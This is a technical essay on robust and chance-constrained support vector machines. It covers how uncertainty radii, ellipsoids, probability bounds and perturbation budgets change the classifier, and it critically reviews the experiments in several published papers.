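subject to score − ρt ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 for every example, and ‖w‖ ≤ t

Raising t makes the first condition harder to meet, so there is no benefit in making t larger than ‖w‖. This trick fails for the best-case classifier because its first condition would contain +ρt, and a larger t would make that condition easier to meet without penalty. If every radius were positive, one could set w = 0 and choose t large enough to remove all the slack without classifying anything.

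### How large radii drive w to zero

Nguyen and colleagues also derived the dual, a companion problem whose maximum equals the minimum of the original one. It has one unknown α for each example, and any example with α = 0 has no influence on w. The dual is to maximise

sum of α − ½ · max(0, ‖sum of αyx‖ − sum of αρ)²

with every α between 0 and C. They omit b and instead add a constant feature to every input. This is convenient but not quite equivalent, because the length of w then includes b, and the perturbation ball allows errors in a feature that has none. Keeping b separate adds the condition that the sum of αy is zero.

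To see where the squared term comes from, write d for the sum of αyx and s for the sum of αρ. For given values of α, the part of the problem that involves w is to minimise

½‖w‖² − d·w + s‖w‖

For a fixed length of w, this is smallest when w points along d. With w of length τ in that direction, it equals ½τ² − (‖d‖ − s)τ, which is smallest at τ = max(‖d‖ − s, 0). An ordinary SVM has w = d, so the radii shorten w by s, or to zero when s is at least ‖d‖.

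One can work out exactly when that happens. If w = 0, every example has a worst-case loss of 1, and the optimality conditions require α = C for any example with a positive loss. Both d and s are then proportional to C, which cancels, so w = 0 is the solution when

sum of ρ ≥ ‖sum of yx‖

If the two classes have equally many examples, this means the average radius is at least half the distance between the class means, and the result also holds with a separate b. For class means 3 units apart, the classifier collapses once the average radius reaches 1.5, whatever the value of C.

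Because only the average radius matters, a few very unreliable examples can ruin the classifier. With 100 examples and class means 3 units apart, one example with a radius of 150 is enough to do this, even if the other 99 inputs are exact. The best-case classifier would effectively ignore that example. It therefore makes sense to remove such examples before training with the worst-case method, or to give them smaller radii than a strict bound would require.

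### One radius for every input

Suppose that every input has the same radius ρ. Bi and Zhang's convex alternative, which minimises the total slack with ‖w‖ capped at γ, makes the effect easiest to see. If the solution reaches the cap, then ρ‖w‖ = γρ, and the worst-case condition becomes

score ≥ 1 + γρ − ξ

Dividing w, b and ξ by 1 + γρ gives the condition for an ordinary SVM, score ≥ 1 − ξ. The division does not move the boundary, and it shrinks all the slacks by the same factor, so it does not change which classifier is best. The only thing that changes is the cap. The worst-case classifier is therefore an ordinary SVM with the cap

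γ/(1 + γρ)

For the best-case classifier, the same steps give the cap

γ/(1 − γρ)

provided that γρ is less than 1 and the solutions reach their caps. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the ordinary SVM that matches the worst case has a cap of 2/3, and the one that matches the best case has a cap of 2. Half the width of the margin is 1/‖w‖, so the shared radius adds ρ to it in the worst case and subtracts ρ in the best case. Here it goes from 1 to 1.5 or to 0.5.

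A shared Euclidean radius therefore only changes how strongly the SVM penalises a long w. In the 2004 digit experiment, where all digits shared one radius, Bi and Zhang solved the version of the problem that caps the length of w. The constant γρ then appears in the constraint whether or not w reaches the cap, so the equivalence is exact. An ordinary SVM with a suitably weaker penalty would have produced the same classifiers, so the lower error rates are not evidence that modelling the noise helped.

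The equivalence also holds for the worst-case objective with ½‖w‖² in place of the cap. In the dual, let A be the sum of the α values and γ the length of the solution w, assuming it is not zero. Scaling the α values to fit the ordinary SVM's optimality conditions gives the matching constant:

Ĉ = Cγ / ((1 + γρ)(γ + ρA))

For example, with a single feature, a positive input at 2, a negative input at −2, ρ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the worst-case solution is w = 0.3 with A = 0.2, so Ĉ is about 0.065. An ordinary SVM with constant Ĉ gives w ≈ 0.26, which is 0.3 divided by 1.15, as expected. Ĉ is always smaller than C when ρ is positive, so a shared worst-case radius amounts to a stronger penalty.

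In a remark in their paper on optimistic optimisation, Norton and colleagues warn that the worst-case objective with a shared radius is equivalent to an ordinary SVM with a different C, if the norm is the same inside and outside the hinge loss. For the proof they cite *Soft Margin Support Vector Classification as Buffered Probability Minimization* (Norton, Mafusalov and Uryasev, 2017), but the theorems there cover a slightly different case. They compare an SVM whose penalty is the unsquared norm ‖w‖ with a problem that has ρ‖w‖ inside the hinge loss and no other penalty. One of the two theorems also assumes that no linear boundary separates the classes. Its rescaling factor divides by the total slack, which can be zero for separable classes.

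The theorems therefore do not directly prove the remark, but the formula for Ĉ shows that it is correct. The second theorem uses the same rescaling, dividing w by 1 + ρ‖w‖.

If the norms do not match, a single shared radius can turn the boundary. Suppose the penalty is still ½‖w‖² but the balls use the maximum norm, and the training set has a positive input at (2, 1) and a negative one at (−2, −1). With a large C, an ordinary SVM has w pointing along (2, 1). With ρ = 0.5, the worst corner of the square around the positive input is (1.5, 0.5), so the worst-case w points along (3, 1). With ρ = 1, the corner is (1, 0) and the classifier stops using the second feature. The boundary turns because the sum norm of w can vary even when its Euclidean length is fixed.

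### Unequal radii turn the boundary

With Euclidean balls, the boundary turns only when the radii differ. Suppose the positive inputs are at (2, 0) and (0, 2), the negative inputs are at (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and C is large enough that no example has slack. By symmetry b = 0, so only the direction of w matters.

The ordinary SVM maximises the smallest distance from any input to the boundary. Its w points along (1, 1), and all four inputs are √2, or about 1.41, from the boundary.

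Now suppose that the inputs at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are exact, while the other two have a radius of 0.4. The worst-case classifier subtracts each radius from the distance before maximising the smallest value. If the unit vector along w is (u₁, u₂), the exact inputs are 2u₁ from the boundary and the uncertain ones 2u₂. Turning w towards the second axis reduces the first distance and increases the second, so the best direction is the one where the two values are equal:

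2u₁ = 2u₂ − 0.4

The solution is (0.6, 0.8). The best-case classifier adds the radius instead, which gives (0.8, 0.6).

| Classifier | Direction of w | Distance of exact inputs | Distance of uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Worst case, radius 0.4 for all | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Worst case, unequal radii | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Best case, unequal radii | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 1.2 |

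The worst-case boundary turns away from the uncertain inputs to leave room for their errors. The best-case boundary moves closer to them, since their true positions may be farther from the boundary than recorded, and leaves more room around the exact inputs.

### Faster training

Problems with unequal radii require an SOCP solver, which is slower than ordinary SVM software. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the training time by removing examples that cannot affect the solution. If an example's worst-case score, score − ρ‖w‖, is above 1 at the solution, its α is zero and training without it gives the same classifier. If the worst-case score is below 1, α equals C. However, calculating these scores requires the solution.

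Their method gets round this by calculating how far a rough solution can be from the exact one. The dual value for any allowed set of α values is never above the minimum of the original objective. The gap G between the two objectives at a rough solution therefore limits how much the objective can still fall. Because of the term ½‖w‖², a w at distance R from the exact solution has an objective at least R²/2 above the minimum. The exact w must therefore be within R = √(2G) of the rough one. This gives limits on each example's worst-case score, in which the score and w are those of the rough solution:

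lower limit = score − ρ(‖w‖ + R) − R‖x‖

upper limit = score − ρ · max(0, ‖w‖ − R) + R‖x‖

The R‖x‖ terms allow for the change in w·x, and the terms with ρ allow for the change in the length of w. The algorithm discards the example if the lower limit is above 1 and fixes α at C if the upper limit is below 1.

For example, suppose a rough w has length 1, an input has length 2 and a score of 2, and ρ = 0.5. When R = 0.3, the lower limit is 2 − 0.65 − 0.6 = 0.75, so the algorithm has to keep the example. Once more training reduces R to 0.1, the lower limit is 2 − 0.55 − 0.2 = 1.25, and the algorithm can discard the example. The algorithm repeats this test as the solution improves, then trains once more without the discarded examples.

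Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on two public data sets, with four values of C from 0.01 to 10 and four radii from 0 to 0.05. They ran each combination 100 times and averaged the running times.

| Data set | Examples | Features | Share screened | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 569 | 30 | 96.5% to 98.9% | 1.07 to 18.96 times |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 57 | 89.3% to 99.8% | 1.54 to 9.85 times |

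(They call the screened items features when reporting these results, but the rule applies to training examples.) The gain varies widely with the settings and is barely noticeable at the low end. The baseline was also a general-purpose convex solver, which they used because Python has no dedicated library for the robust SVM. Yet each run seems to have used a single radius for all examples, and with a single Euclidean radius, an ordinary SVM with a smaller C gives the same classifier. Anyone already tuning C could therefore have used standard software for these problems. The screening rule should be most useful when the radii differ, but the experiments did not cover that case.

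### Choosing between best and worst case

The radii do not determine the parameter's sign. In the buffered-probability paper, Norton and colleagues give the example of blood pressure and weight readings that are each accurate to within 2 units. They suggest setting their method's single parameter to 2 for a pessimistic user and −2 for an optimistic one. Whether the errors are in the training inputs or in later inputs is a better basis for choosing the sign than the user's temperament.

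If the training inputs are noisy and later inputs are clean, the best-case classifier is the natural choice. In the four-point example, the two exact inputs are better evidence of the true boundary, and the best-case classifier gives them more room. The worst-case classifier would let the least reliable records push the boundary away. Norton and colleagues interpret Bi and Zhang's method similarly, arguing that someone who knows later inputs will be free of the noise can benefit from training on an optimistic version of the data. But the optimistic assumption has to suit the noise, as Yang's tests with noise parallel to the boundary showed.

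If the training inputs are accurate and later ones are not, the worst-case classifier is the better choice. Suppose later inputs near (0, 2) and (0, −2) can shift by up to 0.4. After the most harmful shift, they are 1.2 from the worst-case boundary, compared with about 1.01 from the ordinary SVM's boundary and 0.8 from the best-case classifier's.

Bi and Zhang made much the same distinction in 2004. They wrote that their method is meant to recover the original classifier from corrupted training data, which is why they tested it on clean data. They contrasted it with the method in *A Second Order Cone programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data* (Bhattacharyya, Shivaswamy and Smola, 2004), which starts from a normal distribution for each uncertain input and also leads to an SOCP. In Bi and Zhang's account, that method separates the training data under the worst noise instead of the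 most likely noise, to handle uncertain test inputs. They left comparing the two approaches to further research.

The rule has exceptions, since a cautious classifier can help even when the training data are flawed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied their method to missing data, which can affect training inputs as much as later ones, and it outperformed simply filling in the missing values.

Wang and Pardalos object that the best-case classifier cannot guarantee good performance over the whole ball. Training may move an input far from the boundary and treat it as correctly classified, even though most of its ball lies inside the margin. This objection is serious if later inputs can fall anywhere in the ball, but much less so if the ball only describes where one true training input might have been, because the classifier won't have to label the other points.

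Noise is harder to handle when it affects test inputs as well as training inputs. Bi and Zhang say that, strictly speaking, noisy test inputs call for a mixture model or a vote among the classifier's predictions over the possible true inputs. But for a single linear classifier and symmetric noise, the vote matches the original prediction, because more than half of the possible true inputs are on the same side of the boundary as the recorded input.

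Another option is to combine the two assumptions. In 2009, Yang developed an adaptive method that draws on both classifiers and adjusts, for each input, the probability of classifying the original input correctly. Norton and colleagues later suggested that a mixture might avoid the extremes of either approach, but left open which perturbation sets would suit noisy data. If the worst-case and best-case sets are both Euclidean balls, with radii ρ₁ and ρ₂, their effects on the score partly cancel and leave (ρ₁ − ρ₂)‖w‖. The mixture is then a worst-case or best-case classifier with a smaller radius.

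## Chance-constrained classifiers: radii measured in standard deviations

So far the user has had to supply the radius. With a chance constraint, the user can calculate it from two numbers they are more likely to know: how large the noise is, and how often the classifier has to be right despite it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues derived this result for Gaussian noise in 2004. In 2006 the same three researchers (Shivaswamy and colleagues) extended it to any noise with a known mean and covariance. In both cases the training problem is the worst-case support vector machine, with a radius equal to a fixed number of standard deviations.

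### Gaussian noise

An ordinary SVM asks for every score to be at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is the example's slack. The chance-constrained version treats the true input x as random and asks for the same thing with probability κ:

Pr{ y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ } ≥ κ

The recorded input, or an estimate of it, serves as the mean of x. (The 2006 paper prints 1 − κ on the right-hand side, but its formulas for the radius only work if κ is the required probability, as in the 2004 paper.)

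With Gaussian noise of the same σ in every direction, the true score is Gaussian around the recorded one, with standard deviation σ‖w‖, as before. Let z be the normal quantile of κ, meaning that a Gaussian quantity stays above the point z standard deviations below its mean with probability κ. The chance constraint then holds exactly when the threshold 1 − ξ is at least z standard deviations below the recorded score:

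recorded score − zσ‖w‖ ≥ 1 − ξ

This is the worst-case constraint, in the form that Nguyen and colleagues use, with

ρ = zσ

For κ = 0.95, z is 1.64, so requiring a score of 1 − ξ with 95% probability is the same as requiring it everywhere in a ball of radius 1.64σ.

In the earlier example with w = (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 1) had a score of 1.4, and noise with σ = 0.5 took the score below 1 with probability 0.21. This input therefore needs no slack for any κ up to 0.79. At κ = 0.95 the radius is 0.82, the lowest score in the ball is 0.58, and the slack is 0.42.

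The constraint is stricter than requiring correct classification, because it concerns scores below 1, not just below 0. The input in the example has positive slack at κ = 0.95, yet its true score is positive with probability 99.7%. In general, if an example's slack is at most 1, the classifier gets it right with probability at least κ.

For noise with covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of the score is √(wᵀΣw), and the constraint becomes

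recorded score − z√(wᵀΣw) ≥ 1 − ξ

This protects an ellipsoid of size γ = z. Shivaswamy and colleagues show that the lowest score in the ellipsoid is at the recorded input minus yγΣw/√(wᵀΣw), so the most harmful direction is Σw instead of w. With the same w, standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2 for the two features, and γ = 1.64, the worst move for a positive input is about (−0.73, −0.15). Most of the movement is in the first feature because it is noisier, even though the second has the larger weight.

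### When only the mean and covariance are known

Shivaswamy and colleagues then drop the Gaussian assumption and require the constraint to hold with probability κ under every distribution with the same mean and covariance. Their derivation uses a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far below its mean, given only its variance.

Let D be the drop in the score, measured in standard deviations, so that D has mean 0 and variance 1. Take any positive numbers d and a. Whenever D is at least d, (D + a)² is at least (d + a)². But the average of (D + a)² is only 1 + a², so D can reach d with probability at most (1 + a²)/(d + a)². The choice a = 1/d makes this limit as small as possible:

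Pr{D ≥ d} ≤ 1/(1 + d²)

The chance constraint tolerates failure with probability 1 − κ. Setting 1/(1 + d²) equal to 1 − κ gives d = √(κ/(1 − κ)), and the constraint becomes

recorded score − √(κ/(1 − κ)) · √(wᵀΣw) ≥ 1 − ξ

No smaller factor would be enough, because one distribution reaches the limit. For κ = 0.95, the score under this distribution drops by 4.36 standard deviations with probability 5% and otherwise rises by 0.23. An instrument that is nearly exact 19 times out of 20 and badly wrong the other time, always in the harmful direction, would produce such errors. Gaussian noise causes a drop that large about once in 150,000 cases.

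| Required probability κ | Gaussian factor | Chebyshev factor | Probability that the Gaussian factor guarantees for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 3.00 | 62% |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 4.36 | 73% |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 9.95 | 84% |

The last column comes from solving the Chebyshev formula for κ, which gives κ = γ²/(1 + γ²). A classifier trained with γ = 1.64 thus has a guarantee of 95% if the noise is Gaussian and 73% if it is not.

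As Shivaswamy and colleagues note, the Gaussian assumption shrinks the ellipsoid without changing its shape. If all examples share one κ and the user tunes it on held-out data, the Gaussian and Chebyshev versions offer the same set of classifiers with different probabilities attached. The choice of distribution therefore matters only if the user wants to interpret those probabilities.

### Required probabilities below one half

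At κ = 0.5 the Gaussian factor is zero, and the chance-constrained classifier is an ordinary SVM trained on the recorded inputs. Below one half, z is negative. At κ = 0.16, for example, z is about −1 and the constraint reads

recorded score + σ‖w‖ ≥ 1 − ξ

The problem is no longer convex, and the constraint is now Bi and Zhang's best-case constraint with ρ = σ. Their classifier therefore needs no slack for an example whose true input has only a 16% chance of scoring 1 or more. The conversion between ρ and σ is also simpler than the one from the Gaussian penalty, because it doesn't depend on ‖w‖.

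Bhattacharyya and colleagues doubted that anyone would want a constraint that holds only with low probability, since uncertainty should make the requirement stricter. Their doubt is reasonable if later inputs will be noisy, but a low κ can suit noisy training inputs for the same reason the best-case classifier does.

The Chebyshev factor is never negative. It is 1 at κ = 0.5 and falls to zero only at κ = 0. When the noise is skewed, the median of the score can be as much as one standard deviation below its mean, so even a 50% guarantee needs a positive radius. A low κ leads to the best-case classifier only if we know something about the shape of the noise, such as that it is Gaussian.

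### Smaller radii for bounded errors

A radius of 9.95 standard deviations is often too large to be useful. *Chance constrained uncertain classification via robust optimization* (Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues, 2010) obtains smaller radii by using more information about the noise. It replaces Chebyshev's inequality with Bernstein bounds, which use the average of an exponential instead of the average of a square. *Interval Data Classification under Partial Information* (Bhadra, Saketha Nath and colleagues) applies the same idea to data where the user knows the range and mean of each uncertain feature.

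A simple case shows how the method works. Suppose the errors in different features are independent and have mean zero, and the error in feature j is never larger than s_j. For any positive t, the drop in the score reaches a with probability at most

(average of e^(t · drop)) / e^(ta)

Independence turns the average on top into a product with one factor for each feature. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, limits each factor to e^(t²s_j²w_j²/2). If V stands for s₁²w₁² + … + s_d²w_d², the whole expression is at most e^(t²V/2 − ta). This is smallest at t = a/V, where it equals e^(−a²/2V). Setting that equal to 1 − κ gives the amount by which the recorded score must exceed 1 − ξ:

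a = √(2 ln(1/(1 − κ))) · √V

The result is another ellipsoid, with the limits s_j in place of standard deviations. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) uses the same formula in reverse to show that a constraint protected over an ellipsoid of radius Ω holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω²/2).

Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, mention symmetry, a single peak and bounds on the variance as further facts about the errors that allow smaller sets. If each error is symmetric with a single peak at zero, for instance, the least favourable distribution is uniform, with standard deviation s_j/√3, and both the Chebyshev and the exponential radius shrink by a factor of √3. The table gives the radii as multiples of s, for ‖w‖ = 1 and the same limit s for every feature.

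| Known about the independent errors | Inequality | κ = 0.90 | κ = 0.95 | κ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and zero mean | Chebyshev | 3.00 | 4.36 | 9.95 |
| Limits and zero mean | Exponential | 2.15 | 2.45 | 3.03 |
| Also symmetric with a single peak | Chebyshev | 1.73 | 2.52 | 5.74 |
| Also symmetric with a single peak | Exponential | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.75 |

The advantage grows with κ. Raising κ from 90% to 99% more than triples the Chebyshev radius but increases the exponential one by only about 40%. Smaller ellipsoids allow a shorter w, and therefore a wider margin. Ben-Tal and colleagues report wider margins for their classifiers, and better results than the leading alternatives in many of their experiments.

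The gain depends on the features' errors being independent. If one fault shifts every feature together, the drop in the score can reach s₁|w₁| + … + s_d|w_d|, and an ellipsoid based on independent errors will be too small. The Chebyshev version allows for correlated errors if Σ describes them correctly.

For a classifier that relies on few features, the ellipsoid can be larger than necessary. If w has a single non-zero weight of 1, the score cannot drop by more than s, so a radius of 2.45s protects against errors that cannot happen. With equal weights on d features, the largest possible drop is s√d, which exceeds the 2.45s used for κ = 0.95 once there are six or more features. Gorissen and colleagues describe sets that intersect the ellipsoid with a box to apply both limits.

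### Covering the noise or protecting one boundary

All the factors above limit the drop in the score. One can also choose the ball to contain the noise itself with probability κ. This requirement is stricter, and it needs a much larger radius when there are many features.

For Gaussian noise, ‖Δ‖²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The ball that contains 95% of the noise therefore has a radius of σ times the square root of that distribution's 95% point. This radius grows roughly as σ√d, because the distribution has a mean of d. Keeping one input on the correct side of a fixed hyperplane with 95% probability takes a radius of 1.64σ in any number of dimensions, because only the component of the noise along w matters.

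| Features | Radius that covers 95% of the noise | Radius that protects one boundary with probability 95% | Share of the noise within 1.64σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96σ | 1.64σ | 90% |
| 2 | 2.45σ | 1.64σ | 74% |
| 10 | 4.28σ | 1.64σ | 1.2% |
| 100 | 11.2σ | 1.64σ | practically none |
| 784 | 29.2σ | 1.64σ | practically none |

The last row corresponds to a 28-by-28-pixel image. The two radii differ even with one feature, because the covering ball must contain large errors in both directions, but only one direction lowers the score.

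Gorissen and colleagues note that people sometimes confuse these two radii. In their example, ten independent errors each have variance 1, and the user wants a constraint to hold half the time. A ball that contains the errors half the time has a radius of 3.06, and protecting against every error in that ball makes the constraint hold about 99.9% of the time. (They leave out a square root and use 9.3 as the radius, which exaggerates the effect.) The correct radius is zero, because a symmetric error is harmless half the time, even though a ball of radius zero contains the errors with probability zero.

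Lam and Qian (2019), in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, make the same comparison for general optimisation problems and note that several recent methods choose a set that covers the noise. They suggest choosing the radius by validation instead. They split the data in two, solve the problem on one part for a range of radii, and use the other part to pick the best solution that meets the probability requirement.

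The larger radius can make a classifier useless. Suppose two equally large classes of 784-pixel images have means 5 units apart, and every pixel has noise with σ = 0.1. The covering radius is then 2.92, more than half the distance between the means, so the worst-case classifier collapses to w = 0. The radius that protects a single boundary is 0.16, a mild adjustment.

### Limits of the guarantee

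The 1.64σ rule covers one input at a time. If 100 inputs each have exactly a 95% chance of staying above the threshold, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them stay above it is only 0.6%. To keep the chance of any failure to at most 5%, it is enough to limit each input's chance of failure to 0.05%. For Gaussian noise, this raises the radius from 1.64σ to 3.29σ. The same method gives 4.42σ for 10,000 inputs. The Chebyshev radius rises to 44.7σ for 100 inputs and 447σ for 10,000, so a joint guarantee is rarely practical without knowing the distribution.

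The rule also depends on an accurate σ. If the real standard deviation is one and a half times the estimate, a nominal 95% guarantee falls to 86%, and if it is twice the estimate, to 79%. The Chebyshev version has the same problem because it also assumes the covariance is known. If the real standard deviation is twice the estimate, its 95% guarantee falls to 83%.

Li, Bao and Xing (2025), in *Globalized distributionally robust chance-constrained support vector machine based on core sets*, allow for errors in the estimated mean and covariance. Their model treats all the inputs of a class as draws from one distribution, whose mean lies in an ellipsoid around the sample mean and whose spread is at most a chosen multiple of the sample covariance. It has one chance constraint for each class instead of one for each example, so the number of constraints doesn't grow with the data. κ now describes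 the share of a whole class instead of the reliability of one uncertain input. To avoid overly conservative results, the model also limits how far the distribution can be, on average, from selected regions near the likely boundary. The result is a semidefinite program, which is slow to solve at large scale, so Li and colleagues first reduce the number of features with principal component analysis.

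Estimation can bring back the dependence on dimension. Lam and Qian show that the diameter of a standard confidence region for an estimated mean grows with the square root of the number of features, and grows faster when one also estimates the covariance.

The boundary must also be independent of the noise. Noise in later inputs meets this condition because it arises after training, but noise in the training inputs may not, because w is fitted to the noisy records. A cautious user could require protection for every possible w at once. But the largest value of w·Δ/‖w‖ over all w is ‖Δ‖, so the required radius would again be the covering radius.

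Shivaswamy and colleagues describe a sampling method that has a similar difficulty. It avoids the SOCP by drawing random points from each uncertainty set and training an ordinary SVM on them. Its guarantee has to hold for whichever w the training produces, and the number of points it needs grows in proportion to the number of features. With 784 features, their formula requires about 96,000 points for each uncertain input to keep the violation rate within 5% with 95% confidence.

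None of these guarantees applies to perturbations that an attacker who knows w chooses. With 784 features, the noise typically has length 28σ. Random noise of that length changes the score by about σ‖w‖, while a perturbation of the same length pointed against w changes it by 28σ‖w‖.

### Filling in missing values

Bhattacharyya et al. and Shivaswamy et al. tested their classifiers on missing data, where the uncertainty has a natural estimate. They assumed that the features of each class are jointly Gaussian and estimated the mean and covariance with the EM algorithm, which alternates between filling in the missing values and re-estimating the distribution. For an incomplete example, the fitted distribution and the observed features then give a best guess for the missing features and a covariance matrix for the error in that guess.

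If two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the observed one is 1 unit above its class mean, the best guess for the missing one is 0.8 above its own mean. The error in this guess has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. Ordinary imputation uses only the guess, while the chance-constrained classifier also uses the standard deviation. With the Gaussian factor for κ = 0.95, it guards against errors of up to 0.99 in either direction. The observed feature has no error, so the uncertainty ellipsoid is a line segment along the axis of the missing feature.

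Complete examples get a radius of zero, so the radii differ and the method does more than change C.

Filling in missing values in a test input is harder because the estimates depend on the class, which is unknown. The method fills them in twice, once with each class's mean and covariance, and measures how many standard deviations each completed input is from the boundary. It keeps the version that is farther away and predicts the label from the side of the boundary on which that version falls.

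The 2004 experiments used three public data sets: Pima (768 diabetes records with 8 features), Heart (270 heart-disease records with 13) and Ionosphere (351 radar measurements with 34). Bhattacharyya and colleagues deleted half the features from either 50% or 90% of the examples. They trained on nine tenths of the data, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random data sets. They compared the chance-constrained classifier with an SVM trained on the filled-in values, for κ between 0.5 and 1.

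The chance-constrained classifier almost always did better on a worst-case measure of error. The improvement was marginal when 50% of the examples had missing values and significant when 90% did. Its ordinary error did not increase with κ. However, the worst-case measure is flawed because it reverses the label predicted at the ellipsoid's centre whenever the boundary crosses the ellipsoid. Taken literally, this means a wrong prediction at the centre is then counted as correct.

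Shivaswamy and colleagues corrected this in 2006 and used three measures:

- The actual error is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong after filling in the gaps.
- The expected error is the average share of each ellipsoid's volume on the wrong side of the boundary, which they estimated by drawing points uniformly from the ellipsoid.
- The worst-case error is the share of test inputs whose ellipsoid has any part on the wrong side.

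Their main test was telling handwritten 3s from 8s. They deleted 75% of the pixels from half of the training images and from every test image, filled in the training images by linear regression, and averaged the results over ten rounds of deletion. The sizes γ ranged up to 5, which corresponds to κ = 0.96 by the Chebyshev formula. By all three measures, the robust classifier had lower error than the SVM trained on filled-in images.

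They ran similar tests on the Heart, Ionosphere and Sonar datasets. They deleted half of the features from 50% or 90% of the training examples and from every test example, and tried values of γ up to about 1.4. As a benchmark, they trained and tested an ordinary SVM on the complete data. With a suitable γ, the robust classifier's actual error came very close to this benchmark. Its advantage over simple imputation was clearest in the worst-case error.

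The actual error is the best evidence of the three measures. The other two are partly biased toward the robust classifier because they use the same kind of ellipsoid it trains on. An SVM that ignores the ellipsoids also stays the same as γ grows, so its worst-case error can only rise.

The robust classifier still does better on actual error, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Shivaswamy and colleagues plotted the test error for each γ and do not describe a way to choose γ without seeing those results, so the best point on each curve is probably better than what a user would get. They also do not say how they set the limit on ‖w‖, so some of the improvement could come from a stronger overall penalty on w rather than from using information about which values were missing.

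## The ordinary support vector machine as a robust classifier

The worst-case classifier gives every input its own ball and assumes that they all move to their worst points at once. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider this too pessimistic. They instead limit the total length of the perturbations and prove that if no linear boundary separates the training data, the resulting classifier is an ordinary SVM. The penalty on the length of w, which textbooks usually justify as keeping the classifier simple, therefore also protects against input noise.

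### A disturbance budget

Suppose an opponent may move all m training inputs, as long as

‖Δ₁‖ + … + ‖Δ_m‖ ≤ c

The constant c is the disturbance budget. The opponent can spread it evenly or spend it all on one example. For any given w and b, Xu and colleagues show that

largest total hinge loss = ordinary total hinge loss + c‖w‖∗

provided the data are non-separable, meaning that every linear classifier gets at least one training example wrong.

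Moving an input by Δ lowers its score by at most ‖Δ‖‖w‖∗, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the score falls. The total increase in loss is therefore at most c‖w‖∗.

The opponent can also reach this limit. Since the data are non-separable, some example is on the wrong side of the boundary and already has a positive hinge loss. If the opponent uses the whole budget to move this example in the most harmful direction, its score falls by c‖w‖∗ and its loss rises by the same amount.

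The proof uses non-separability only in its second half, which needs one example with a score of at most 1. If every score is above 1, the opponent must use part of the budget to lower a score to 1, where the hinge loss starts. For example, with a single feature, a positive input at 2, a negative input at −2, w = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5, both scores are 2. The opponent can lower neither score below 1.5, so the worst-case loss is zero, while the formula gives 0.5.

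The two training problems then have different solutions. In this example, every w of at least 2/3 has a worst-case loss of zero, but minimising the hinge loss plus 0.5|w| gives w = 0.5. With more features, any boundary farther than c from every input has zero worst-case loss if w is long enough, so minimising the worst-case loss under this budget does not necessarily give the widest margin.

The penalty in the theorem is c‖w‖, while the usual SVM has ½‖w‖². For the Euclidean norm, Xu and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent after a change of constant. One can find the constant by comparing gradients. After division by C, the SVM's penalty has a gradient of length ‖w‖/C, and the gradient of c‖w‖ has length c. Both point along w, so they balance the hinge loss at the same w when

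c = ‖w‖/C

The implied budget of any trained SVM can be calculated from C and the length of w. If C = 1 and w has length 2, the budget is 2, or 0.02 per example for a training set of 100.

The theorem also covers other sets of perturbations, provided the opponent can move any single example by up to c and cannot exceed the budget in total. An opponent who can move only one example therefore produces the same penalty as one who can divide the budget freely. This means an SVM's penalty protects against one bad record as much as against many small errors.

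Bounding the disturbances in the maximum norm leads to a penalty on the sum norm of w, and bounding them with an ellipsoid leads to a penalty that differs by direction. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why rescaling features to equal variance often improves an SVM. In their view, rescaling amounts to assuming that the noise is larger in features that vary more. They also suggest splitting the training data into two halves, treating one as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the differences between them to choose the norm and the size of c.

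### Setting the budget from a noise distribution

If the user knows the distribution of the noise, Xu and colleagues offer two ways to calculate c. One is to set c to a quantile of the sum of the perturbation lengths. If that sum is at most c with probability 95%, then with the same probability the total hinge loss at the true inputs is at most the ordinary hinge loss plus c‖w‖∗. Unlike a chance constraint on a single input, this bound also holds when w has been fitted to the noisy records.

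The user can also set c to the expected total disturbance. If the training set combines several sources with known error sizes, the user can put a distribution on c. The worst-case loss is linear in c, so averaging it over that distribution replaces c with its mean. Xu and colleagues present this as an alternative to choosing c by cross-validation.

The two rules nearly agree when the noise affects many examples. For 100 examples with 100 features each and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 in every feature, the length of each perturbation is close to σ√100 = 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.07. The sum of the 100 lengths has a mean of about 99.8 and a 95% quantile of about 100.9.

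Both budgets are much larger than the effect of the noise because they include the full length of every perturbation, not just its component along w. The solution collapses to w = 0 under the same rule as for separate balls, with c in place of the sum of the radii. With 50 examples in each class, this happens once c reaches 50 times the distance between the class means, so a budget of 100 produces a useless classifier if the means are 2 units apart or closer. Yet a boundary halfway between means 2 units apart is 1 unit from each, or ten standard deviations of the noise.

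### Is a budget less pessimistic than separate balls?

Xu and colleagues argue that replacing a perturbation budget of c, shared across m examples, with a separate ball for each example can multiply the penalty on w by m. The opponent can use the whole budget on any one example, so the smallest balls that allow everything the budget allows each have a radius of c. The perturbation lengths can then add up to mc.

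The argument is sound when errors affect few examples. Suppose one of 100 records is wrong by up to 1 unit, and nobody knows which. A shared budget of 1 covers this error and adds ‖w‖ to the loss. With a separate ball for each record, every ball would need a radius of 1, which could add as much as 100‖w‖.

When every example is noisy, however, the budget is at least as pessimistic as the separate balls, and can be much more so. If each input can move by up to ρ, the budget must be at least mρ to allow all m inputs to move that far at once. Such a budget allows every pattern of movement that the balls allow and many others, such as one input moving by mρ while the rest stay still.

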